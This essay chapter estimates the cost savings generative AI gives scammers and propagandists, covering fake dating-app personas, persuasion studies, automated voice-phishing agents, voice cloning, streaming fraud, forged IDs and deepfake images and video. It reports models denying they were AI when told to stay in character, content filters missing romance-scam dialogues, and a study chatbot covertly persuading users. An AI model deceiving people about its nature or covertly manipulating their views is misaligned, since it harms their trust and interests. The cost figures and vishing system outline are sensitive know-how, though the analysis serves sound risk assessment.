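#### The dating-app network

The best evidence of such conversations at scale comes from the fake dating apps that Anthropic shut down, which had 4,700 AI personas and carried 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their US users saw about three AI personas for every real person. Each user had a quota of messages and matches and paid for more with in-app coins, so the studio earned money directly when a persona kept someone talking. Its software also faked likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

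The studio paid its gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, neither of which Claude could do. It also paid them for messages, but a smaller AI model suggested three replies each time and the worker only had to tap one. The workers' role had become convincing users that the other profiles were real.

Anthropic published neither token counts nor what the studio paid, so the cost of the text can only be estimated. The estimate below assumes that for each message the model read 2,000 tokens of instructions and recent conversation and wrote 40 tokens. The cheap model costs $0.50 per million tokens, GPT-6 Luna's output price, again applied to input as well. The expensive model costs $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. The human typists send two messages a minute and earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, the range Musser found for Russian propaganda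 workers.

| Who writes the 2.36 million messages | Estimated bill for two weeks | Per user reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $2,400 | $0.10 |
| Expensive model | $50,000 | $2.00 |
| People at $1.41 an hour | $28,000 | $1.11 |
| People at $9.53 an hour | $187,000 | $7.50 |

Almost all of the cost of running the model comes from processing input. With the cheap model, the 40-token replies cost less than $50 in total, while processing the instructions and the conversation again before every reply costs about $2,360. The total would be lower with discounts for repeated text and higher with longer conversation histories. The studio bought access through resellers, whose prices may have been quite different.

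What one study paid gives a rough check on these estimates. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid about $0.05 for a political conversation in which Claude typically wrote five replies. At that rate, about a cent per reply, the dating apps' messages would have cost about $24,000, which lies between the two estimates.

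On these figures, the cheap model costs between a twelfth and an eightieth as much as human typists, but the expensive model costs more than the worst-paid humans. So the insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was cheaper may well have been right at the time. Model prices have fallen a lot since, so a syndicate comparing costs today might reach a different answer.

#### Why conversation saves the most

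Scammers could already use templates for single messages for free. Generating a tailored message saves perhaps twenty minutes of work per target, but an attacker could skip tailoring and accept a lower success rate. A month-long conversation takes hours of someone's time for every victim, and a template can't sustain it for long. Generated text therefore saves the most labour in long conversations, even though each message costs more to generate than a single tailored email.

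AI companies' safeguards also added little to scammers' costs. Gressel and colleagues told Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to stay in character, then asked whether they were AI. All three denied it every time. The researchers also generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three common content filters. No filter flagged more than 18.8% of the dialogues, and the flags were always for innocent remarks. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the dating apps, because no single exchange revealed that the user was paying to talk to a machine he believed was a person.

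The saving is smaller as a share of the whole scam's cost. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds pay $70 to $100 to set up a social media or dating profile with a purchased identity. The same money would buy conversations with 700 to 1,000 people at the cheap model's price. Insiders also insisted that experienced staff must handle the last stage, taking the victim's money, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. Once AI handles the first two stages, these staff could become a bottleneck, much as money mules are in bank fraud.

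### Cheap propaganda and effective propaganda

Scammers and propagandists both need to persuade people, and AI is now very good at doing that in written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional fundraisers. On British policy questions, the AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

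In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation of about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something unrelated, people who talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more. The fundraisers had worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity, and they earned £140 an hour for the study.

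Suppose a fraudster running a bogus charity pays someone $5 an hour, so that a ten-minute conversation costs $0.83, while a conversation with an AI costs $0.05 and raises three times as much. The AI then brings in about 54 times as much per dollar. But the fraudster also has to get people into the conversation. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, they spent $199.74 on ads and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. At that price, each of the fraudster's conversations costs $4.46 with a person and $3.68 with the AI, and the uplift falls from 54 to about 4. Most of the remaining uplift comes from the AI raising more per conversation, and it is uncertain whether people who gave away part of a £1 bonus would be as easily persuaded to give their own money.

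The AI's advantage also depended on how much it could write and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. A scammer who pretends to be human can't send 300 words in a second, which is why Gressel's agent wrote short messages and waited. The scammer still gets a cheap agent that can keep chatting without tiring, but probably loses much of the advantage measured in the experiment.

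Whether AI saves a political campaign money can depend on the cost of reaching people. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. In the $74 version, running the model accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68 cost of each conversation, so a free model would save about 1%.

Even the chatbot's cost advantage over advertising depends on a generous assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in an experiment would remain in real life, where people pay less attention to ads. They used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%, and left the chatbot's effect at full strength. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Models have since improved, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language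 Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer ones persuaded survey participants better than campaign ads did. But a chatbot three times as persuasive would still cost at least $16 per vote on these assumptions, because the campaign would have to pay just as much for each conversation.

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much such a company could secretly change its users' views. The researchers built a chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal version and then had a single conversation in which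 the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, although a broader three-question index showed a small effect. The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to raise it.

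Hidden persuasion had less effect only partly because the arguments rarely appeared. Users who did receive them shifted their views only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. A passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument, and in a typical conversation with hidden persuasion, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

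These results don't contradict those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured what happens once people are having a conversation about a political question. This study measured how much influence reaches people who are planning a trip or checking a fact. Neither study tested propagandists who flood social media with posts. They also need people to notice their posts, though, and producing ten times as many doesn't make readers spend ten times as long reading them.

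The effect of generated text can fade over months, which matters more for propaganda than for fraud. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. A scam only has to work until the victim pays. But a propagandist who wants to influence an election has to reach people shortly before they vote or keep reaching them, and pays for their attention each time.

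A weak effect can still be good value if it costs almost nothing. Changing a chatbot's hidden instructions takes a few minutes, and Velez and colleagues point out that even a very small shift could matter in a close election. The main risk for the company would be losing its users' goodwill. People in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the study. More forceful persuasion would probably change more minds, but it would also make the manipulation easier to notice.

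## How much do synthetic voice and audio save?

A synthetic voice can read a script aloud, hold a live phone conversation or copy a particular person's voice. The savings depend on what it replaces. A recording replaces a few minutes of someone's time, and a live conversation replaces a paid caller for the length of the call. A copied voice replaces an impersonator good enough to fool people who know the real speaker, whom the attacker might not find at any price. Only this last job needs voice cloning, in which a speech model imitates recordings of a real person. For the other two, an attacker can use a speech company's stock voices.

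### Reading a script aloud

A robocall plays the same recording to everyone who answers, so a fraudster has to make it only once. ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, charged $0.04 per 1,000 characters, or about a minute of speech, for its v4 Turbo model in late 2026. A 30-second message therefore cost about two cents to generate, and the fraudster could instead record it himself in a few minutes. The phone calls cost far more. Twilio (2026), which sells phone connections to software developers, charges $0.014 a minute for calls to most US numbers, so 100,000 answered calls billed at one minute each cost $1,400.

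Synthetic speech saves more when every recording is different, such as when each one includes the victim's name and bank. Generating 100,000 different half-minute messages costs about $2,000. A person would need 833 hours to read them aloud, which would cost about $4,200 at $5 an hour.

Stock AI voices already sound human enough for scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips of scam calls to 22 people. Stock AI voices read half of the clips, and two American men read the same scripts for the other half. The listeners correctly labelled only 37.5% of the clips, which is worse than guessing. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The sample is small, and the men read scripts with the "ums" already written in, which may have made them sound artificial, though workers in scam call centres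 also read from scripts.

### Holding a phone conversation

Voice phishing, or vishing, means tricking people over the phone into giving away information or money. It has been harder to scale than email phishing because each call needs a person to make it. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system called ViKing to replace the human caller. Twilio places the call, Google's speech recognition transcribes what the victim says, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, and ElevenLabs speaks it in a stock voice. The system took about 1,000 lines of code.

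The researchers tested ViKing on 240 people, each of whom played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. Two of the callers made harmless requests, such as a courier asking for the company's address. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, or the secretary's password or social security number. Of the 240 participants, 124 disclosed the information.

Warnings made a large difference. Figueiredo and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 60 and warned each group more strongly than the last:

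- In the first group, which was only told to act professionally, 46 people disclosed the information.
- In the second, which heard that secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers, 35 did.
- In the third, which also received examples of sensitive information, 23 did.
- In the last, which heard that fraudsters had already attacked the company by phone, 20 did.

Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 put the caller off without refusing, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email.

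Success rates in real attacks are probably lower, because the participants had agreed to take the calls and play a helpful employee, and they had nothing to lose since the information was fictitious. The researchers did not test human callers, so the experiment can't show whether ViKing was more or less persuasive than a person.

#### How real ViKing sounded

Participants gave mixed reports of ViKing's realism. About 63% rated the experience as comparable to or better than a normal phone conversation with a person, but 35% found the voices mostly or completely artificial. Participants also complained about interruptions and long pauses, and in a quarter of the calls the average delay before a reply was more than 2.1 seconds. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges.

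These figures imply that many people gave sensitive information to a caller they believed was a machine. If 197 of the 240 participants recognised an AI and 124 disclosed the information, at least 81 did both. Some may have exaggerated their suspicions in hindsight, or become suspicious only during one of the other calls. But ordinary companies also use automated callers, so a machine's voice is not a clear sign of fraud. Participants who found the voice more realistic were more likely to disclose the information, although the correlation was weak (0.195, where 1 is perfect).

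#### From the phone call to the theft

ViKing stopped once it had the information. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether a voice agent could also use it, for example by logging in to a bank account and transferring money while the victim was still on the phone. Their agents, which ran on GPT-4o and could operate a web browser, attempted five scams five times each on real websites and succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts (36%).

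This setting was more artificial than ViKing's because the researchers played a credulous victim themselves, so the study did not measure persuasion. In many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard password. ViKing had similar trouble when people spelled words out letter by letter.

Fang and colleagues put the average cost of a successful scam at under $0.75, but they left out the cost of failed attempts. The bank transfer required 26 browser actions and worked once in five attempts. The successful run cost $2.51, so if each failure cost as much, the cost per success was about $12.50. Most of the $2.51 paid for processing the text of the bank's web pages, so cheaper speech would have saved little.

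Both studies used models that are now long out of date. ElevenLabs advertises a delay of about 0.6 seconds for its current speech-to-speech models. The success rates are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the cost can be recalculated from ViKing's records of how much speech and text each call used.

### What a call costs in 2026

An average attack call with ViKing lasted 109 seconds and cost about $0.39. Speech synthesis made up 72% of that cost. Dividing the cost per call by each group's success rate gives $0.50 per success in the least-warned group and $1.16 in the most-warned group.

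The table prices the same call at late-2026 rates. It uses Twilio for the phone line, ElevenLabs for speech and live transcription, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for which OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. It assumes that Twilio rounds the call up to two minutes and ElevenLabs charges for transcribing all 109 seconds.

| Part of the call | Amount used | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
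| Phone line | 2 minutes | $0.014 per minute | $0.028 |
| Synthetic speech | 1,397 characters | $0.04 per 1,000 | $0.056 |
| Transcription | 109 seconds | $0.22 per hour | $0.007 |
| Text the model reads | 1,632 tokens | $2 per million | $0.003 |
| Text the model writes | 282 tokens | $10 per million | $0.003 |
| Total | | | $0.097 |

The call now costs about a quarter of what it did in 2024, mainly because synthetic speech costs a fifth as much. At ViKing's success rates, each success would cost $0.13 to $0.29. Ready-made services cost about the same or somewhat more. LiveKit, which hosts voice agents, estimates that a complete agent costs about $0.048 a minute, or $0.09 for this call. ElevenLabs charges $0.08 a minute for its phone agents, or $0.15 for this call.

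Talking is still much more expensive than texting. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for its cheap GPT-6 Luna model, a fifth of the rate assumed for the dating apps in the previous section. At the actual rate, each of those text messages would cost about $0.0002, and one minute of the phone call would cost more than 200 times as much.

#### Compared with a human caller

Human and AI callers both need a phone line, so the saving depends on the other costs. Without the line, the AI call costs $0.069, or about $2.26 per hour of conversation. A person is also paid for time spent dialling and waiting for an answer. If a human caller talks for half of each paid hour, AI is cheaper when the wage is above about $1.13 an hour. With ElevenLabs' ready-made agent, the break-even wage is $2.40. At ViKing's 2024 prices, it was about $5.80, so many low-wage call centres would have lost money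 by switching.

The next table includes the phone line. The lowest and highest wages are what Musser found for Russian propaganda workers, and the middle one is an assumption. None comes from a scam call centre.

| Caller's hourly wage | Human call | AI call | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.41 | $0.11 | $0.10 | 15% |
| $5.00 | $0.33 | $0.10 | 71% |
| $9.53 | $0.61 | $0.10 | 84% |

If AI and human callers succeed equally often, the uplift per dollar at $5 an hour is about 3.4. It would be lower if the AI were less persuasive. Even if the AI were free, the line would still cost $0.028, one-twelfth of the cost of the human call, which limits how high the uplift can go.

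AI also makes a calling operation easier to expand. ElevenLabs' $990-a-month plan allows 40 calls at once, while a call centre would need 40 people for that many. Each additional call still costs almost ten cents.

Neither table includes the cost of finding people to call or of replacing blocked phone numbers. Twilio charges $1.15 a month for a US number. If a phone company blocks the number after 50 calls, replacing it adds about 2.3 cents per call. Call authentication, which checks whether a caller may use a number, could add more.

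### Copying a particular voice

Cloning a voice takes very little audio. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) used a commercial system to clone the voices of 100 public figures from online interview and podcast clips that averaged about 12 seconds. They asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person.

| Pair of recordings | Share of answers that said "same person" |
|---|---|
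| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% |

The different people in the last row were of the same gender and similar in age and accent group. On these figures, a clone closes about three-quarters of the gap between a similar stranger and the real person. But for about a quarter of the clone pairs, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people.

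*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted 73% of fake voices, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones sounded realistic but, unlike some AI-generated faces, did not seem more human than the real thing.

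None of these tests closely resembles a call from a relative in trouble. Listeners did not correctly name the public figure they were hearing in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, but a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years. Tang and Groh cite earlier research which found that people are less likely to mistake two recordings of the same person for two different people when they know that person. Familiarity might help the grandmother notice a bad clone, but it might also lead her to blame the differences on a cold or a poor connection. She would also be frightened and have no reason to listen for a fake, whereas the people in these experiments were calmly comparing clips.

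Synthetic voices are sometimes used to fool a machine instead of a person. Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 2023 *Vice* article whose author got into a bank account with an AI-generated voice. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's voice-recognition system might accept a clone even if a person would hear it as someone else.

#### When cloning is worth the trouble

An AI agent can speak in a cloned voice, or a person can talk through software that changes their voice. ElevenLabs charges $0.12 a minute for its voice changer, so disguising the caller's voice for 109 seconds costs about $0.22. The attacker must also find a recording of the right person and link it to the victim's phone number, which can cost more than the software.

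Suppose a scammer calls older people at random and claims to be a grandson in trouble. If the caller earns $5 an hour, each call costs $0.33. To use a voice clone, the scammer must first identify a real grandson and find a recording of him. If this takes ten minutes, it adds $0.83 in wages, and the cost of an attempt rises to about $1.38. Cloning therefore pays only if it makes the call at least four times as likely to succeed. If AI did the research for a cent, the call would only have to succeed 1.7 times as often.

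Executives are better targets for cloning. Many have given interviews or speeches that anyone can download, and an employee fooled by the clone may transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. For a fraud that costs $500 to attempt, an extra dollar for a clone pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by 0.2%, for example from 10% to 10.02%.

#### Evidence from real frauds

Criminals have cloned executives' voices since at least 2019, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported a case that Figueiredo and colleagues cite. It is hard to tell how much cloned voices contributed to the Singapore fraud or the $129 million case, because the fraudsters also used other deceptions, such as fake lawyers and video calls with live face-swapping.

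There is less evidence for family-emergency scams. INTERPOL (2026) launched a public awareness campaign in October 2026 and warned that deepfakes increasingly target private citizens, including through impersonation. The warning shows that police take the threat seriously, but not how many victims would have paid a caller who claimed to be their grandson without using a cloned voice. Victims may not know either, because someone who heard a crying stranger on a bad line may later conclude that the voice was a clone. To estimate the uplift from cloning, researchers would need to compare the success rates of similar scam calls with and without a clone, counting the calls that failed.

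### Streaming fraud with AI music

In music streaming fraud, a fraudster uploads tracks, uses software to play them repeatedly, and collects the royalties, so the sound doesn't have to fool anyone. AI can supply the tracks cheaply. At ElevenLabs' price of $0.15 a minute, a three-minute song costs $0.45.

The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, they make up more than half of its new music. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the fraudulent share is still 85%, real listening to AI tracks makes up less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

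AI tracks draw few listeners, but not because they sound fake. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of 9,000 people could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which partly explains the small audience, but uploads have also grown much faster than listening. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that the service received about 60,000 AI tracks a day in January 2026. AI tracks already accounted for 1% to 3% of streams at that point. Over the next nine months, uploads rose by half while the share of streams stayed within the same range.

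Music In Africa also reports that 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks received at most 3% of streams, and at most 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for no more than about a third of the fraud. The rest involved other music, so fraudsters have alternatives to AI. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies and benefits from concern about AI music, but these figures suggest most streaming fraud on its service doesn't depend on AI.

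A fraudster also needs accounts to play the tracks and has to avoid detection, and cheaper songs don't reduce either cost. Detection matters because Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated.

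## How much do generated images and video save?

A generated image costs about as much as a minute of synthetic speech, while a minute of generated video costs about 150 times as much. In August 2026, Google charged from $0.02 for an image and $0.10 a second for video of ordinary quality. But attackers can often copy a real picture or clip for free, in which case AI saves them very little. It saves the most when the picture or clip they want doesn't exist, such as footage of a particular executive ordering a payment.

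### Profile pictures

People who set up fake profiles for scammers have long used stolen photos, but the fraud researcher Maimon told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they increasingly generate the faces instead. Stealing a set of photos might take five minutes, or about 42 cents of labour at $5 an hour. Google charges $0.034 a picture for one of its cheaper image models, according to *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*, so five pictures of an invented person cost 17 cents.

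The pictures have to look like an ordinary person, and the same one each time. Stolen photos do both, but a suspicious victim may find the originals with an image search. Generated pictures have no originals to find, which may be worth more than the labour they save. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds pay $70 to $100 to set up a profile with a purchased identity. If generated pictures made the profile last 10% longer, the compound would gain $7 to $10 for the 17 cents it spends on them.

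Scammers seem to have managed well enough without generated images and video, though. Graphika, a company that investigates deceptive networks online, found little use of generative AI in the romance scams it reported on in 2025, although it has seen more since, according to its *Fauxmantic Overtures*. Generated faces are more useful to someone who needs thousands of them at once. Generating five pictures for each of the 4,700 personas on the dating apps that Anthropic shut down would have cost about $800. Stealing that many sets of photos would have taken one person about 390 hours, or roughly $2,000 of labor at $5 an hour.

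### Forged documents

Forging an identity document by hand is a skill that can take years to master, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) describes a Californian who took a card printer and blank plastic cards to New York and sold counterfeit IDs for $250 to customers who used them to work for a food delivery company.

Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept a photo or scan of an identity document, so a forger no longer needs to make a plastic card. In 2024, 404 Media tested a website that sold photos of fake IDs for $15, according to Biometric Update's *A big-box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some*. The reporters ordered a picture of a California driver's licence that appeared to be lying on a carpet. They used another of the site's fakes to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange, though this single success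 doesn't show how often such fakes work.

The photo costs about one-seventeenth as much as the plastic card, but AI may account for little of the difference. The site's operator, who pleaded guilty in February 2026, had run it since about 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Good image generators weren't publicly available then. Customers chose a type of document and whether it should look like a scan or a photo taken on a table. Ordinary software could have produced these images by filling in templates, and prosecutors didn't mention AI in their announcement.

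The average price is also uncertain. The site produced at least 10,000 fakes, which would have brought in $150,000 at $15 each, but the operator agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. He may have sold many more than 10,000, charged more for some of them, or held cryptocurrency that rose in value.

The crimes these documents make possible matter more than their price. Prosecutors say the documents let people get past identity checks and launder money. Herley argued that the supply of money mules limits theft from bank accounts. An account opened in an invented name can serve the same purpose as a mule's. Suppose a forged photo costs $15 and one in ten gets an account opened. Each account then costs $150 in documents, while a single mule account received more than $499,000 in the Singapore fraud. A cheap image can therefore ease the shortage of accounts that limits the whole operation,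 which cheaper phishing emails cannot do.

A document alone often isn't enough, because many institutions also ask for a live picture of the customer's face. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly combine stolen or AI-generated documents with face-swapped video. Shufti, an identity-verification company, attributes 11.9% of the deepfake identity fraud it tracked in 2025 to documents and 42.3% to wholly invented faces, according to ASIS International. These figures are weak evidence, since Shufti sells identity checks and can't count the fakes it misses.

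Forged receipts and invoices usually get an easier check, such as an office worker glancing at the date and the total. Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime* cites a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that AI is making it easier to manipulate applications for subsidies and benefits. Europol also notes that email payment fraud often includes well-made false invoices. Reliable prices for forged receipts are hard to find, probably because anyone with an image editor could already make one.

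In an example with invented figures, editing a receipt by hand might take 15 minutes, which costs $1.25 at $5 an hour. Generating one costs about $0.07, plus a minute to check it, for a total of $0.15. This saves 88%, but only $1.10, which adds about 6% to the profit on a false refund claim of $20. The number of claims someone can make before a shop notices probably matters more.

### Sexual images of real people

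Someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a person they knew once had to edit photographs by hand or pay an editor. Two hours of a skilled editor's time at $20 an hour would cost $40. The security company Group-IB (2026) found criminals advertising deepfake photos of all kinds for $10. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, can be far cheaper per image because one subscription may cover many images.

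These apps can do a lot of damage while earning very little. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes trademark documents suggesting that one app earned just over $45,000 in subscriptions between December 2023 and July 2024. At a hypothetical average price of 10 cents an image, that would amount to about 450,000 images, which shows how poorly revenue measures the number of people hurt.

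#### Why a dollar measure fails here

Uplift per dollar compares AI with the cheapest alternative, but many people who make these images would never have used an alternative. Without the app, a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would probably have done nothing rather than pay an editor $40. He also isn't trying to make money, so there is no profit to compare with the cost.

The ratio also means little when the cost is close to zero. If the price of an image falls from 10 cents to 1 cent, uplift per dollar rises tenfold, but almost everyone who would pay 1 cent for the image would also pay 10. Whether people make the image probably depends more on how easily they can find the app and whether they expect to be caught.

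In a fraud, the attacker still has to persuade the victim and collect the money after making the fake, so expensive later steps can limit the harm. A fake sexual image harms the person it depicts as soon as someone makes or shares it, and it doesn't have to fool anyone. A classmate who knows that a nude is fake can still use it to humiliate the girl in it, so labelling rules offer her little protection.

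The dollar measure misses most of the harm even in extortion, which does have a financial aim. In late 2025, someone targeted a UK secondary school with AI-generated abuse images of its pupils, as Jarvis recounts in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*. If a school refuses to pay, the attempt counts as a failure and raises the attacker's cost per success, even though the pupils are harmed whether or not the school pays.

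A dollar measure works better for the businesses that sell the images, because they want a profit and have to spend money to stay online. Jarvis found that the Telegram bots that make sexual deepfakes depend on referral networks, backup websites, payment routes and outside suppliers of image generation.

#### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, publishes the most detailed counts. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Over the same period, reports containing such material rose 154%, from 193 to 491 (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). The growth rates differ so much partly because a single report can contain one image or many.

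The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so those with realistic AI material made up about 0.16%. Analysts can't count what offenders keep on their own devices, so this small share doesn't show that AI images are rare. It also doesn't measure how serious the images are. In *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, Jacques (2026) reports that 65% of the 3,443 AI videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos.

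Image generators also let offenders use ordinary photographs to abuse children they have never met. The harm depends on how many children offenders target, how severe the images are and how widely the images spread, which the price of an image does not reflect.

### What a minute of fake video costs

In early 2025, Google charged $0.50 a second, or $30 a minute, for its Veo 2 video model, according to Tech.co's *Google's New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*. Google's newer Omni Flash model costs $0.10 a second, or $6 a minute. After an update in August 2026, low-resolution video cost about $0.03 a second, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*. Google charges for every clip, including unusable ones. If one clip in four is usable, a usable minute costs $24 at the Omni Flash price.

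Criminals also pay for services that imitate a particular person or change a caller's face during a live call. Group-IB reports prices of $1,000 to $10,000 for real-time deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* gives the same range for renting face-swapping software, but it draws on Group-IB's research, so it isn't independent confirmation. Kaspersky's *Deepfake services now 400 times cheaper* says deepfake videos on criminal marketplaces used to cost $300 to $20,000 a minute.

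| What the buyer gets | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generated video, 360p | $1.80 a minute | Google's price, from TechRepublic |
| Generated video, 720p | $3 to $24 a minute | Google's price list |
| Generated video, 4K | $18 to $36 a minute | Google's price list |
| Deepfake made to order (older adverts) | $300 to $20,000 a minute | Weak: adverts seen by Kaspersky |
| Live face-swapping | $1,000 to $10,000 | Weak: figures from Group-IB |

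The criminal prices are weak evidence because they are asking prices, which perhaps no one pays. Both security companies sell protection against such crimes, and Kaspersky thinks many of the adverts are scams aimed at would-be buyers.

The services also differ too much for a simple comparison. Google charges for new footage, while face-swapping software changes the appearance of a person who is already on camera. If a rental lasts a month, a gang that pays $1,000 and uses the software for 100 hours spends about 17 cents a minute, while one that pays $10,000 and uses it for 10 hours spends almost $17 a minute. Live face-swapping could therefore cost much less or much more per minute than generating ordinary video, and it still requires someone to sit in front of the camera.

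Criminals pay a large markup for still images. The $10 photo in Group-IB's list costs about 300 times as much as an image from Google's cheaper model. Buyers may be paying partly to avoid an AI company's refusals and watermarks, and partly because they don't know how to make the picture themselves.

### Celebrity investment adverts

Fake interviews with famous people are one of the oldest uses of deepfakes in fraud. *Week 30*, from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says scammers there particularly like to impersonate members of the federal government and other well-known Swiss people. The video has to make a fraudulent investment look respectable long enough for a viewer to click or leave a phone number.

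At $0.10 a second, a 30-second video advert costs $3 to generate. Without AI, the scammer could put an invented quotation next to a real photograph for almost nothing. Generated video therefore doesn't save him money on production, and it is worth the $3 only if it attracts more victims.

A $3 generated video doesn't have to attract many more people to pay for itself. In the chatbot study by Chen and colleagues, each conversation that began with an advert on Meta's platforms cost $3.63 in advertising. If a scammer pays a similar price for each enquiry, the video costs less than one enquiry. In a campaign with a $10,000 advertising budget, it pays for itself if it raises the response by 0.03%. Making 100 versions, to replace those that platforms remove, would use only 3% of the budget.

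The scammer has other expenses too. it-daily's *Investment scam* describes how investigators traced links from one suspicious cryptocurrency platform to 208 fraudulent domains. They also followed a campaign in which a deepfake persona recommended a company's shares. The price rose as high as $27.87, the organisers sold their shares, and by the end of the observation period the price had fallen to $14.27. To profit, the organisers first had to own the shares, which probably cost them far more than the video did.

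### Political fakes and falsely captioned footage

A propagandist who wants a video of a riot can generate one, or put a false caption on footage of a real riot in another country. Finding and relabelling an old clip might take ten minutes, or $0.83 at $5 an hour. Generating ten seconds of new video costs $1 at Google's price, plus perhaps the same ten minutes of work, for a total of $1.83. The AI clip costs about 2.2 times as much, so it's better value only if its effect is greater by more than that ratio.

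A propagandist who can use an old clip doesn't need to stage the scene with actors, so the old clip is usually the right comparison. The price gap is much larger when the alternative is staging. If staging costs $300, the AI clip is about 160 times cheaper.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from the 2024 elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They concluded that similar content made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case they priced, Reason reports. One supposed deepfake in the database they used, kept by *Wired*, turned out to feature a hired actor.

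Kapoor and Narayanan also describe several "cheap fakes", deceptive media made without AI. One person slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Another cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, which made him appear to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with its message and don't need a sophisticated fake to convince them.

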